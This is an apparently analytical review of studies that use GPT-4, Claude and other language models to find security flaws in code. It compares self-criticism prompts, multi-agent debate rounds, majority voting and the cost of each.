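Khare and colleagues named a flaw type and asked GPT-4 whether the code had it. Tamberg and Bahsi thought that a practical tool should name the type itself, so they asked which flaws, if any, a file contained. Their files came from the Juliet Java collection, where each test case has flawed and sound versions of similar code. They put the two versions into separate files, deleted all comments and renamed anything that gave the answer away, such as functions with "good" or "bad" in their names. They also dropped cases that spread over several files, so each remaining file held everything needed to judge it.

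This left 15,174 files, too many to run at 2024 prices. The researchers picked 17 flaw types, all from MITRE's list of the 25 most dangerous weaknesses or subtypes of those, and randomly drew 17 flawed and 17 sound files for each type, for a total of 289 flawed and 289 sound files.

Juliet files can contain flaws other than the intended one, so the researchers scored each file only on its intended type. A report of that type, or of an accepted parent or child, counted as a real finding in a flawed file and as a false alarm in a sound one. If the model reported only some other type in a sound file, that counted as correct. A review could therefore improve the score just by changing the type of a false alarm.

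The basic prompt told GPT-4 Turbo to act as a security researcher. With this prompt, the model reported the type of flaw a file was built around in 134 of the 289 flawed files and 131 of the 289 sound ones. It could often identify the type but could barely tell whether the flaw was present.

One file with no vulnerability shows how this can happen. It has two functions that send commands to a database. One inserts a value into the command unsafely, but the value is a fixed word that no attacker can change. The other takes user input but handles it safely. CodeQL, SpotBugs (a free bug finder for Java), GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus all reported SQL injection. Claude 3 Opus gave the verdict "yes" even though its answer noted that the value was fixed and that nobody could currently exploit the code. Khare and colleagues had found a similar mistake in Juliet Java, where GPT-4 reported that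 a number might overflow although its value could only be 2. Errors like these look easy for a reviewer to catch, because the evidence against them is in the same file.

Review could not correct some other errors. Even GPT-4 Turbo's best combination of prompts found none of the flaws in four of the 17 types, and those four account for 68 of its 118 missed flaws. The models often described these flaws correctly but assigned them to a related type, a mistake that rereading the code does little to fix. For example, they labelled the sending of passwords over an unencrypted connection as CWE-319 (cleartext transmission of sensitive information), while the scoring accepted only CWE-523 (unprotected transport of credentials) or its parent.

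### Four ways to re-evaluate an answer

Tamberg and Bahsi compared RCI, self-refinement and the short, two-call form of each, always in the same conversation as the first answer. In RCI they asked the model only for problems with that answer, and in self-refinement they asked for general feedback. Short self-refinement is the closest of the four to Khare and colleagues' self-reflection step.

| Review after the basic prompt | Calls per file | Real findings (of 289) | False alarms (of 289) | Precision | Recall | F1 | Total cost |
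|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 134 | 131 | 51% | 46% | 0.48 | $4.38 |
| RCI | 3 | 140 | 49 | 74% | 48% | 0.59 | $17.47 |
| Self-refinement | 3 | 135 | 91 | 60% | 47% | 0.52 | $22.00 |
| Short RCI | 2 | 133 | 80 | 62% | 46% | 0.53 | $11.07 |
| Short self-refinement | 2 | 119 | 70 | 63% | 41% | 0.50 | $9.72 |

All four prompts reduced false alarms, and RCI reduced them most, by 82. None greatly reduced the number of missed flaws. RCI found a net six more real flaws, while short self-refinement found 15 fewer.

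Tamberg and Bahsi suggest that full RCI beat its short form because the separate criticism gave the model clues for its final verdict, but they did not test this. The basic prompt asked for a verdict in a set format, whereas the criticism turn let the model write freely about the code, so some of the gain may come from having room to reason rather than from criticism itself. A second free-form review that did not mention problems would have been a useful comparison.

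Self-refinement also gave the model a separate turn to comment, but it removed only about half as many false alarms as RCI. One likely reason is that a request for general feedback lets the model approve its first answer, as ChatGPT usually did with mathematics problems in the original self-refinement experiments. RCI asks the model to find problems, and on the sound Juliet files there was often one to find, since 45% of the first answers were false alarms.

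### Criticism after other opening prompts

The researchers then added RCI to eight more opening prompts. Four were taken or adapted from earlier studies. One added the call sequence, one required a proposed fix for each flaw, one included six worked examples (three flawed and three sound), and one was the data-flow prompt. The researchers wrote the other four themselves. Two were versions of the data-flow prompt, one with added hints, including that the file might contain no flaw, and one rewritten as step-by-step reasoning. The other two were an eight-step security review and a review based on a general checklist for programmers.

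| Opening prompt | Real findings, before → after RCI | False alarms, before → after RCI | F1, before → after RCI | Right verdicts (of 578), before → after RCI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 134 → 140 | 131 → 49 | 0.484 → 0.586 | 292 → 380 |
| Data flow | 150 → 171 | 102 → 57 | 0.555 → 0.662 | 337 → 403 |
| Data flow with hints | 163 → 165 | 110 → 61 | 0.580 → 0.641 | 342 → 393 |
| Call sequence | 146 → 131 | 123 → 59 | 0.523 → 0.547 | 312 → 361 |
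| Required fix | 161 → 153 | 168 → 112 | 0.521 → 0.552 | 282 → 330 |
| Step-by-step data flow | 142 → 146 | 72 → 65 | 0.565 → 0.584 | 359 → 370 |
| Eight-step review | 160 → 161 | 88 → 85 | 0.596 → 0.602 | 361 → 365 |
| Checklist review | 144 → 142 | 116 → 110 | 0.525 → 0.525 | 317 → 321 |
| Six examples | 157 → 168 | 132 → 146 | 0.543 → 0.557 | 314 → 311 |

The data-flow prompt with RCI was GPT-4 Turbo's best combination by F1 and by correct verdicts, and the only one where RCI clearly reduced both kinds of error. With RCI, the model found 21 more real flaws and raised 45 fewer false alarms. With the call sequence, RCI removed 64 false alarms but also 15 real findings. That trade-off might suit a developer who wants fewer reports to read, but perhaps not someone auditing a payment system.

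With the six-example prompt, RCI added 11 real findings and 14 false alarms. F1 still rose slightly because it does not count sound files that were correctly passed. Tamberg and Bahsi wrote that the checklist was the only prompt that did not benefit from RCI, but the six-example prompt's accuracy fell from 54.3% to 53.8%.

F1 is a weak measure on this test set for another reason. A program that reported all 17 flaw types for every file would find all 289 flaws and raise 289 false alarms, giving an F1 of 0.667, slightly higher than the best result with RCI. Accuracy avoids this problem because such a program would be right only half the time.

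Tamberg and Bahsi say the gains after the step-by-step prompts were small because those prompts had already made the model write out the relevant information, leaving criticism little to add. The checklist result also fits this explanation, since the checklist run cost nearly as much as the eight-step run and the extra cost came mainly from longer answers. The six-example prompt doesn't fit, because it was cheap and asked for no extended analysis.

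The number of errors left by the opening prompt does not predict the gain either. The checklist left 261 wrong verdicts and RCI corrected only four on balance, whereas the data-flow prompt left 241 and RCI corrected 66. The starting accuracy determines how well the model has to review its answers to make a net gain, but what it had already written in the conversation seems to have affected how well it reviewed them.

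### Repeated runs and majority votes

A second answer can differ from the first by chance, even at temperature 0. To measure this, Tamberg and Bahsi ran the basic prompt three times. The runs gave 134, 133 and 130 real findings and 131, 130 and 133 false alarms, so the number of correct verdicts varied between 286 and 292. The drop from 131 false alarms to 49 with RCI is far larger than this variation, unlike the changes of three or four verdicts after the eight-step, checklist and six-example prompts.

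These runs measure variation only in the basic prompt's short answers. RCI produces much more text, so its runs could differ more from one another, but the researchers report only one RCI run for each opening prompt.

They also combined three runs of the basic prompt by majority vote, counting a file as flawed only if at least two runs reported the intended type. The vote gave 133 real findings and 133 false alarms and cost $13.16, the same as three single runs. The runs were nearly identical at temperature 0, so voting could change few results.

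Voting did better when the answers varied more. The researchers raised the temperature to 0.7 and took a majority vote of three runs of the eight-step prompt.

| Eight-step prompt | Real findings | False alarms | Right verdicts (of 578) | F1 | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One run, temperature 0 | 160 | 88 | 361 | 0.596 | $13.40 |
| RCI, temperature 0 | 161 | 85 | 365 | 0.602 | $45.94 |
| Majority of three runs, temperature 0.7 | 164 | 60 | 393 | 0.639 | $40.81 |

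For this opening prompt, voting over three independent answers beat one answer followed by a round of self-criticism, at a slightly lower price. The experiment does not show that voting alone caused the difference, because the table has no single run at temperature 0.7. Testing whether review helps requires a comparison at matched cost, and this is one of the few early ones for security code.

The researchers also tried tree of thoughts, a more elaborate procedure. At each of the eight steps, the model wrote three candidate answers, and three further calls each voted for the best one. This took 48 calls per file, so they tested it on only three flaw types, or 102 files. For relative path traversal (CWE-23), false alarms rose from 2 to 11 of 17 sound files. For unchecked array indexes (CWE-129), they fell from 15 to 5, but the model also found three fewer real flaws. For password fields that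 show the password on screen (CWE-549), the model found nothing either way. The test cost $49.08, against $2.38 for a single pass over the same files, and the researchers did not extend it.

### What the extra turns cost

RCI raised the price of the basic prompt from $4.38 to $17.47, about four times as much for three times as many calls. It raised the price of the data-flow prompt from $9.33 to $34.58. Each later call has to include the code and the earlier replies, and the criticism is extra output, which providers charge for at two to five times the input rate. Tamberg and Bahsi concluded that RCI usually multiplied costs by three or more.

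These sums are still small. With the basic prompt, RCI cost about 3 cents per file instead of 0.8, and it removed 82 false alarms for an additional $13.09, or about 16 cents each. Reading and dismissing a false report would take more than 16 cents' worth of a person's time. The longer running time may have been the bigger drawback in practice, since the data-flow run went from 4.8 hours to 20.5, though the researchers warn that running times varied a great deal with the providers' load and limits.

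Shorter criticism cost less and kept much of the small benefit of full criticism. With the step-by-step data-flow prompt, Tamberg and Bahsi asked the model to summarise the problems in no more than five sentences, which cut the cost from $43.61 to $34.12. This produced 140 real findings and 63 false alarms, compared with 146 and 65 after full criticism and 142 and 72 without criticism.

The conventional tools were free and finished in under a minute. SpotBugs, with a security plug-in, found 152 real flaws and raised 23 false alarms. The data-flow prompt with RCI found 19 more real flaws but raised 34 more false alarms. The prompt's F1 was slightly higher (0.662 against 0.655), but SpotBugs gave more correct verdicts (418 against 403). The conventional tools need code that compiles, while a language model can read a fragment.

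### GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus

The researchers ran three of the prompts on two more expensive models, the original GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, to see whether the results held.

| Model and prompt | Real findings | False alarms | Right verdicts (of 578) | F1 | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, data flow | 154 | 98 | 345 | 0.569 | $19.35 |
| GPT-4, data flow with RCI | 148 | 37 | 400 | 0.624 | $66.79 |
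| GPT-4, eight-step | 174 | 55 | 408 | 0.672 | $23.32 |
| Claude 3 Opus, data flow | 141 | 71 | 359 | 0.563 | $19.32 |
| Claude 3 Opus, data flow with RCI | 112 | 50 | 351 | 0.497 | $65.29 |
| Claude 3 Opus, eight-step | 137 | 18 | 408 | 0.617 | $26.87 |

RCI worked on GPT-4 much as it had on GPT-4 Turbo, removing 61 false alarms but also six real findings. On Claude 3 Opus it removed 21 false alarms and 29 real findings, so precision rose a little while every other score fell. The two models' first answers were similar, with slightly fewer errors from Claude 3 Opus, so the difference came mainly from how each model responded when asked to find problems. One run per model is weak evidence of a general difference between them, but it is enough to show that RCI does not help every capable model.

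The eight-step prompt did better than RCI on both models at less than half the price, and Tamberg and Bahsi recommended it over RCI for practical use. It asks the model to work through input handling, data flow, existing protections, unreachable code and other points before giving its verdict, whereas RCI has the model review its answer afterwards. Many newer models write out long reasoning before they answer even without such instructions, so a round of self-criticism may add less to their answers than it did to GPT-4 Turbo's short ones.

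The eight-step prompt may also have done well partly because it suits the test files. It tells the model to keep false alarms to a minimum, to ignore unreachable code, and not to report a flaw when outside input does not directly control the value. Many sound Juliet files are sound for one of the last two reasons. Tamberg and Bahsi developed and compared their prompts on the same 578 files, with no separate set held back for a final test.

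### What the totals leave open

After the basic prompt, GPT-4 Turbo had 292 right verdicts and 286 wrong ones. For a net gain, RCI only needed to correct a slightly larger share of the wrong verdicts than the share of right verdicts it changed to wrong. Runs that began with more right verdicts mostly gained less.

We can't tell from the published totals how many individual verdicts changed. RCI's net gain of 88 could consist of 88 corrections and no new errors, or of as many as 271 corrections and 183 new errors. The upper extreme is hard to believe because the model would have had to reverse 454 of its 578 verdicts, but a few dozen new errors are plausible. We can be sure of a minimum number of new errors only where a total moved in the wrong direction. RCI lost at least 15 real findings after the call-sequence prompt and at least 29 on Claude 3 Opus, or 21% of that model's real findings.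 It created at least 14 new false alarms after the six-example prompt.

There is also less independent evidence than the number of files suggests. Khare and colleagues point out that artificial collections like Juliet come from a limited set of templates, and files within one flaw type tend to get the same verdict. SpotBugs, for example, reported SQL injection in all 17 flawed files of that type and in all 17 sound ones. If criticism leads a model to notice the fixed value in one template, a whole group of verdicts can change at once, and the same skill may help little with code that follows no template.

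Half of the test files are flawed, which also inflates precision. If GPT-4 Turbo performed equally well on 1,000 functions from PrimeVul, where only 2.9% are vulnerable, the basic prompt would find about 13 of the 29 flaws and raise about 440 false alarms. After RCI it would find 14 and raise about 165, so a developer would still read roughly 12 false reports for each real one. The true number of false alarms would probably be higher, because the Juliet scoring ignored any that named a type other than the intended one.

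## Role-playing reviewers and the number of discussion rounds

Tamberg and Bahsi asked GPT-4 Turbo for problems with its own answer in the same conversation. Other researchers split the work between separate instances of a model, often called agents, and gave each one a role, such as auditor, critic or defence lawyer. In 2025 and 2026, three teams used real functions to test how the number of discussion rounds affected the score of such a system. In one system the score fell with every round after the first, in another it peaked at two rounds, and in the last it was still rising at three.

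### An auditor and a critic

The later systems build on GPTLens, which Hu, Huang and colleagues designed for smart contracts in *Large Language Model-Powered Smart Contract Vulnerability Detection* (2023). They had noticed that GPT-4 was more likely to name the real flaw if it gave several varied answers, but that this also produced more false alarms. GPTLens therefore separates searching from checking. One or two auditors each list up to three flaws, with the function concerned and their reasoning. A critic then scores each finding for correctness, severity and how much an attacker could gain from it, and the system reports the finding with the highest score.

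GPT-4 plays all the roles. Hu and colleagues argue that it can still catch its own mistakes, because judging one claim about one function is easier than searching a whole contract. In one case, an auditor reported that a function called another contract before updating its own records. The critic pointed out that the supposed call only wrote to a log.

GPTLens was tested on 13 contracts, each with one publicly recorded flaw, and every set-up was run three times per contract. A trial succeeded only if the reported function, flaw and reasoning all matched the public record. Two comparison set-ups replaced the critic, one with a random choice and the other with a perfect choice made by someone who knew the answer.

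| Set-up | Successful trials (of 39) | Contracts solved at least once (of 13) |
|---|---|---|
| One auditor, one finding | 13 | 5 |
| One auditor, three findings, random choice | 7 | 6 |
| One auditor, three findings, critic's choice | 18 | 10 |
| One auditor, three findings, perfect choice | 25 | 10 |
| Two auditors, three findings each, critic's choice | 23 | 9 |
| Two auditors, three findings each, perfect choice | 29 | 10 |

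These controls separate the effects of the wider search and the check unusually well. Asking for three findings put the real flaw on the list in 25 trials, but choosing one at random lost most of that gain. The critic chose correctly in 18 of those 25 trials, so both the search and the check contributed. The two main results, 76.9% of contracts with one auditor and 59.0% of trials with two, come from different set-ups.

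However, every contract in the test had a flaw, and the system only had to choose the best finding. The experiment therefore could not show whether the critic would reject all findings about a sound contract.

### Vulnerable and repaired versions of the same function

PrimeVul provides a harder test. Besides its main collection of functions, most of which are not vulnerable, it has a test set of 435 pairs, each made up of a C or C++ function from just before a security fix and the same function from just after it. The two versions share at least 80% of their text, so a model has to notice what the fix changed.

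Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in which the model flags the vulnerable version and clears the repaired one. In the other pairs, it flags both versions, clears both, or flags only the repaired one (a reversed pair). Ding and colleagues, who created PrimeVul, found that GPT-4 with step-by-step reasoning got only about one pair in eight right.

Pairwise accuracy can mislead on its own. Tossing a coin for each function would give 25% correct pairs, more than most of the systems below achieved, but also 25% reversed pairs. A correct pair contains two right verdicts, a reversed pair none, and any other pair one, so the share of right verdicts is 50% plus half the difference between the shares of correct and reversed pairs.

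In *Let the Trial Begin*, Widyasari, Ang and colleagues (2025) tested both their own system, VulTrial, and GPTLens on these pairs. With the newer GPT-4o in both roles, GPTLens flagged 66% of the vulnerable functions and 62% of the repaired ones. The critic's average score was 6.67 out of 9, well above the threshold of 5 for calling a function vulnerable, even though it was prompted to be harsh. The critic had ranked findings well when one was known to be real, but it often failed to reject all the findings for a repaired function.

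### Three ways to stage a discussion

VulTrial is the mock court described in the literature review by Kaniewski and colleagues. One agent, playing a security researcher, lists possible flaws. Another, playing the code's author, disputes each flaw or accepts it and proposes a fix. A moderator summarises both sides. After one or more rounds, a review board rules on each flaw, and the system flags the function only if the board finds at least one flaw that is valid, highly severe and in need of an immediate fix.

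All four agents ran on GPT-4o. With one round of discussion, VulTrial got 18.6% of pairs right, compared with 10.1% for GPTLens and 9.2% for a single agent that reasoned step by step. The researchers then trained the moderator further on 50 pairs of examples, which raised the score to 22.1%. They used this version to test more rounds.

*MAVUL* (Li, Joshi and colleagues, 2025), also built on GPT-4o, has two agents discuss a function. An analyst examines the function and can look up the functions that call it and the ones it calls. An architect reads the analyst's verdict and full reasoning, and either agrees or explains what the analyst has to reconsider. *MAVUL* prompts the architect to be neutral, because an architect in an opposing role kept objecting to details even when it accepted the verdict. The discussion ends when the two agree or after three rounds.

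Li, Joshi and colleagues tested MAVUL on 200 pairs from JitVul, a collection that adds the surrounding code to PrimeVul functions. Their scoring was stricter than VulTrial's. Another GPT-4o instance, which knew the correct answer, checked whether the analyst had named the flaw that the patch fixed. By this measure, a single agent got 1.5% of pairs right without the look-up tools and 3.5% with them.

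*Three Heads Are Better Than One* (Peng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents ReasonVul, which gives its agents different methods instead of opposing interests. One agent, on Microsoft's Phi-4, checks the function against rules from a secure-coding standard. Another, on Meta's Llama 4, compares it with a similar past flaw and its fix. The third, on DeepSeek-V3, describes how an attack might work and looks for a weakness that would allow it. If the three agents agree, the system accepts their verdict. Otherwise, they read one another's reasoning and answer again at the same time, until they agree or reach a set number of rounds. If they still disagree, the system labels the function not vulnerable.

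### Scores at each number of rounds

The table gives correct and reversed pairs as shares of all pairs, followed by the shares of vulnerable and repaired functions that each system flagged. Several figures are calculated from the published scores. The ReasonVul rows come from PrimeVul's validation set, which Peng and colleagues used to choose the number of rounds.

| System and rounds | Correct pairs | Reversed pairs | Vulnerable functions flagged | Repaired functions flagged | Right verdicts |
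|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VulTrial, 1 | 22.1% | 11.7% | 57.5% | 47.1% | 55.2% |
| VulTrial, 2 | 20.0% | 12.2% | 59.8% | 52.0% | 53.9% |
| VulTrial, 3 | 18.6% | 11.5% | 63.2% | 56.1% | 53.6% |
| MAVUL, 1 | 3.5% | 15.5% | 3.5% | 15.5% | 44.0% |
| MAVUL, 2 | 10.0% | 42.0% | 14.0% | 46.0% | 34.0% |
| MAVUL, 3 | 17.5% | 33.5% | 23.0% | 39.0% | 42.0% |
| ReasonVul, 0 (majority vote) | 21.7% | 12.3% | 60.6% | 51.3% | 54.7% |
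| ReasonVul, 1 | 26.5% | 7.7% | 65.0% | 46.3% | 59.4% |
| ReasonVul, 2 | 30.4% | 5.4% | 65.0% | 40.0% | 62.5% |

In VulTrial, more discussion made the system more likely to flag both vulnerable and repaired functions. With three rounds instead of one, it found 25 more vulnerable functions but also flagged 39 more repaired ones, and it got 15 fewer pairs right, a fall of 3.5 points. Three earlier runs of VulTrial had a standard deviation of 0.7, so this fall is probably not due to chance.

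The researcher agent's list of suspected flaws shrank from 4.22 per function to 3.43, because it often withdrew a flaw after the author agent disputed it. A longer list therefore does not explain the extra false alarms. In the first round, the author agent accepted 1.73 flaws for each one it disputed, and in the third it accepted 3. Widyasari and colleagues interpret this as a growing willingness to concede. Part of the shift may also come from the withdrawals, which removed disputed flaws and left those the author agent was more likely to accept. Either way, the review board had fewer objections to weigh.

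MAVUL's rise from 3.5% to 17.5% is the strongest published evidence in this group for adding rounds, but its share of correct verdicts fell from 44.0% to 42.0% over the same rounds. Both shares are below the 50% that a program would score by clearing every function. After one round, the analyst had found 7 of the 200 vulnerable functions and wrongly flagged 31 of the repaired ones. After three rounds, it had found 46 and wrongly flagged 78.

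Most of the harm came in the second round, when false alarms rose from 31 to 92. In the third, the reviewers found 18 more flaws and raised 14 fewer false alarms. Li, Joshi and colleagues did not test a fourth round, so it is unclear when further rounds would stop helping.

In the case they describe in detail, the exchange clearly helped. The analyst first found no flaw in a function that copies data into memory. The architect objected that the only check on whether the data would fit was an assertion, which developers can switch off in released software. The analyst looked again and reported the real flaw.

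The false-alarm figures for MAVUL are hard to interpret. Counting only yes/no answers, the three-round system flagged 69.5% of vulnerable functions and 55.5% of repaired ones. The GPT-4o judge found that only a third of the reports on vulnerable functions named the right flaw, but that 70% of the reports on repaired functions named the flaw the patch had removed. It is not obvious why a model would name a flaw more often after it has been fixed. The judge may have been stricter with the vulnerable versions, although Li, Joshi and colleagues checked it by hand on 50 pairs and found it more than 95% accurate.

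ReasonVul is the only one of the three in which extra rounds improved the verdicts on both vulnerable and safe functions. The first round of debate found more flaws and raised fewer false alarms than a majority vote. The second removed more false alarms without a net loss of real findings. F1 rose from 57.2% to 61.5% and then to 63.4%. The scores declined from the third round on. Peng and colleagues attribute the decline to the growing length of the conversation but did not test that explanation.

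The researchers then ran the two-round system on the 435 test pairs. It got 40.0% of pairs right, almost ten points above the validation result, with an F1 of 72.5%. That difference is larger than the whole gain from debate, and the researchers do not explain it. The usual risk is that a setting chosen on one set of functions does worse on another. ReasonVul still flagged 175 of the 435 repaired functions as vulnerable.

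Debates on general questions seem to benefit from more rounds than these. In *When Order Matters* (2026), three models debated 50 difficult science questions and made most of their gains by the fourth round. *The Value of Variance* (2026) reports that accuracy in ordinary debate rose by roughly two to three percentage points for every five extra rounds.

The three vulnerability systems ran on different functions, models and scoring rules, so comparing them can't show which number of rounds is best. In each case, the developers tested their own system. Peng and colleagues chose their number of rounds using separate data before the final test, which is the safest method. Li, Joshi and colleagues compared round counts on the same 200 pairs that produced their headline score. Widyasari and colleagues planned on one round from the start, but they trained the moderator on single-round discussions,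 which may have put longer ones at a disadvantage.

### Verdicts that depend on code outside the function

The test itself may partly explain the low pairwise scores. *Everything You Wanted to Know About LLM-based Vulnerability Detection* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) argues that many functions cannot be judged alone. In one of its examples, a developer had repaired a function by giving a counter more room. GPT-4o was given only the repaired function and still classified it as vulnerable, because memory allocation might fail and the function did not seem to handle this. That reasoning was sensible given the code it had, but the project's own allocation routine, defined elsewhere, stops the program when allocation fails, so the problem could not occur.

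Their evaluation method, CORRECT, supplies the missing code. They built 2,000 pairs of vulnerable and repaired functions, each with the relevant called functions, type definitions and global variables, and ran 13 models on 400 of the pairs. The functions averaged about 1,600 tokens and the added context about 13,200. Without the context, most models were right on 50% to 55% of functions. With it, and with stricter checks on the reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 was right on 67% of functions and 37% of pairs. Its precision was close to 80%, but no model found more than about half of the flaws.

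Context accounts for only part of the improvement. The prompts also marked the statements and parameters to consider, which the researchers had worked out from the known flaw. If a model flagged a repaired function for an unrelated reason, they told it to set that reason aside and look again, up to four times. They counted a false alarm only if the model reported the flaw that the patch had fixed. Nobody reviewing unfamiliar code could give such hints, so the same model would probably achieve less than 37% in practice.

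MAVUL's look-up tools are a more realistic way of supplying context, but their effect was mixed. With the architect but without the tools, the analyst found 22.5% of the flaws and wrongly flagged 25.5% of the repaired functions. With the tools, it found 23.0% of the flaws and wrongly flagged 39.0% of the repaired functions. The share of correct pairs rose from 9.0% to 17.5%, but the share of correct verdicts fell from 48.5% to 42.0%.

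### Extra calls and the exchange itself

A discussion between agents also uses more calls to the model, and extra calls can help even when the agents don't see each other's answers. VulTrial makes four calls per function with one round and ten with three. Its one-round version on GPT-4o cost about $32 for the whole test set, compared with $8.10 for a single agent. A fair comparison would spend the same $32 on independent answers and take a vote, a method Tamberg and Bahsi used in one of their tests. Neither the VulTrial nor the MAVUL experiments include this comparison.

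Widyasari and colleagues point out that VulTrial on the cheaper GPT-3.5 cost $7.46 and got 15.6% of pairs right, compared with 9.2% for a single GPT-4o agent. But it also reversed more than twice as many pairs as the single agent. It was right on 50.7% of all functions, compared with the single agent's 51.3%, so the apparent gain came from flagging more functions, not from classifying them more accurately.

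Removing roles from VulTrial gives some idea of how much the discussion helps. With only the researcher and the review board, the system flagged 332 vulnerable functions and 309 repaired ones. Adding the author and the moderator reduced these to 250 and 205, which removed 82 real findings and 104 false alarms. Deleting the same number of findings at random would have removed about 96 real findings and 90 false alarms, so the discussion did only slightly better than chance. The published result for removing the moderator alone is identical to that of a different set-up in the paper, so one of the two is probably a copying error.

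For MAVUL, the comparison without an architect is the analyst's first verdict, which gave the same 3.5% as one round. The later gains may have come from the architect's comments or from the chance to try again. To separate the two, the researchers would have needed to ask the analyst to reconsider without comments. A later section describes a controlled test of second rounds without assigned roles.

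ReasonVul comes closest to a proper control, because its zero-round version already combines three independent verdicts by majority vote. Two rounds of debate raised pairwise accuracy by 8.7 points over that baseline, but the rule for disagreements also changed. After a debate, functions the agents still disagreed on were labelled not vulnerable. On the test set, this rule scored 4.1 points higher than a majority vote after the debate, so it may account for a large part of the gain, though not all of it. Labelling more functions not vulnerable cannot uncover more flaws, so the rise in flaws found, from 60.6% to 65.0%, must have come from agents that changed their verdicts during the debate.

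Peng and colleagues claim a much larger benefit from debate. They report that, among 542 functions on which the agents first disagreed, debate reached the correct verdict on 389, while majority voting would have done so on only 49. The figure of 49 does not fit their other results. The three agents working alone gave a total of about 1,526 correct verdicts on the 870 test functions, but the counts for functions with and without initial disagreement allow at most 1,245.

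The choice of models seems to have mattered at least as much as the debate. On the test set, the agents using Phi-4 and Llama 4 got 25.3% and 20.9% of pairs right alone, and 24.6% when they debated each other. The DeepSeek-V3 agent got 27.8% alone, and adding either of the others raised this to at least 32%. Debate therefore helped only when it included the strongest agent. Each agent had its own model and its own method, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of the two. Agreement is also weak evidence that a flaw is real. A later section describes ten reviewers that confirmed a nonexistent flaw in OpenSSL.

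Li, Xu and colleagues compared longer reasoning with repeated independent answers more directly, though with one model and no roles. They made a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 reason for longer by inserting the word "Wait" each time it was about to finish. Accuracy rose at first and then fell below its starting point, and the model found fewer flaws as it became more cautious. When they instead took a majority vote over three, five or eight separate answers, accuracy generally kept rising and the model found at least as many flaws. The full-size DeepSeek-R1 also reasoned its way from right answers to wrong ones. It did so in 6 of the 21 repaired functions that it wrongly flagged and DeepSeek-V3 cleared, even though it had recognised the fix.

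iAudit, a system for smart contracts by Ma, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Combining Fine-tuning and LLM-based Agents for Intuitive Smart Contract Auditing with Justifications*, uses both methods but keeps them apart. A specially trained model answers five differently worded versions of the yes/no question, and the majority decides. Only then do two other agents, a ranker and a critic, debate which of ten explanations fits best, so their discussion cannot spoil the verdict. The verdicts were right on 91% of the test functions, while the chosen explanation matched the true cause in 38% of cases.

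## A controlled test of a second review round

The systems in the previous section combined a second round of discussion with assigned roles, look-up tools or a new rule for settling disagreements, so the effect of the second round itself was hard to isolate. Song (2026), in *More Rounds, More Noise*, gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 the same material with and without a second round, and tested three versions of that round that differed only in what the second reviewer received. The second round found a few more errors but raised many more false alarms, and F1 fell in all three versions.

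### One review and three kinds of second round

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the 30 test items in Korean: 10 Python files, 10 technical tutorials and 10 scripts for talks. Each contained five planted errors: a factual mistake, a contradiction, something that would fail in its intended setting, something a reader could misunderstand, and an omission. A program compared the reviewer's findings with the planted errors by line number and wording, and counted any unmatched finding as a false alarm.

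Every condition began with a fresh-session review, in which the model sees the finished work but not the conversation that produced it. The baseline ended there. In the question-only condition, the reviewer wrote follow-up questions, and a second reviewer in a new session received the item and the questions. In the question-and-answer condition, another session answered the questions first, and the second reviewer received the answers too. In the independent condition, the second reviewer received only the item, and Song pooled the two lists of findings.

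The table gives averages per item. Rows with a second round combine both rounds. A repeat is a finding that matches a planted error already on the list.

| Condition | Real findings (of 5) | False alarms | Repeats | Precision | Recall | F1 | F1 on code files only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One review | 2.64 | 5.23 | 1.43 | 30% | 53% | 0.376 | 0.354 |
| Second round, questions only | 2.96 | 9.17 | 3.27 | 20% | 59% | 0.293 | 0.308 |
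| Second round, questions and answers | 3.03 | 8.47 | 3.70 | 20% | 61% | 0.303 | 0.284 |
| Independent second round | 3.10 | 9.70 | 5.60 | 17% | 62% | 0.263 | 0.255 |

Song ran the independent condition once on each item and the others three times. F1 was 0.073 lower for the question-and-answer version than for one review (95% confidence interval 0.040 to 0.105), so chance is an unlikely explanation. One review had the highest F1 on 25 of the 30 items. On the other five, the first review had found unusually few errors, which left more for a second one to add.

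The answers made no measurable difference. F1 was 0.303 with them and 0.293 without, a gap well within chance. This is less surprising given that the session that answered the questions had no access to the original conversation either. It had only the item and the questions, so it could not add outside evidence, as a human author can by explaining why the code is the way it is.

One review also scored highest on the code files, but there were only ten of them and Song did not test that result separately. Song writes that the gap between one review and the second-round versions was smallest for documents, but in the published scores it is largest for documents in all three comparisons. One review scored 0.446 on documents, and the second-round versions scored 0.334, 0.361 and 0.318.

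### The price of one more real finding

Over all 30 items, one review found about 79 of the 150 errors and raised about 157 false alarms. Adding the question-and-answer round brought the totals to about 91 errors found and 254 false alarms. The second round added about 12 real findings and 97 false alarms, or about 8 false alarms for each real finding.

The paper also reports 4 to 5 new false alarms per new real finding in one place and about 9 in another. Its tables support 8 to 12, depending on the condition, with the highest ratio in the question-only round. The figure of 4 to 5 is close to the 3.2 to 4.5 false alarms that a second round added per item, so Song may have mislabelled a per-item rate.

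Song counts repeats against precision, so a reviewer who describes one planted error in two ways is penalised for the second description. With repeats excluded, precision still falls from about 0.34 with one review to 0.26 with questions and answers and 0.24 in the other two versions, and F1 falls from about 0.41 to between 0.35 and 0.37. Repeats account for roughly 40% of the total F1 loss in the question-and-answer and independent versions. They take a developer some time to read, but much less than the hour it can take to rule out a false alarm.

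The independent condition does not seem to support Song's conclusion that repetition makes review worse. One review produced 9.3 findings per item and two pooled reviews produced 18.4, almost twice as many, while false alarms slightly less than doubled. The second reviewer seems to have done about as well as the first, and the low F1 comes from combining two lists of ordinary quality. Song notes among the limitations that pooling gave this condition twice as many chances to report something, but does not change the conclusion.

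A majority vote combines independent reviews in the opposite way, by removing findings. When Song took three single reviews of each item and kept only the findings that appeared in at least two, F1 was 0.393, slightly above the 0.376 of a single review. The vote takes three model calls, one fewer than the question-and-answer procedure.

Merging can also work without a vote. *SWR-Bench* (2025) is a collection of 1,000 proposed code changes from real projects. In one test, Gemini 2.5 Flash reviewed each change ten times, and one more call merged the ten reports. Recall rose from 13.9% to 30.4% and F1 from 15.3% to 21.9%. Those scores imply that precision stayed at about 17%, so the merging step must have discarded many of the false alarms from the ten reviews. Most of the gain came from the first five reviews.

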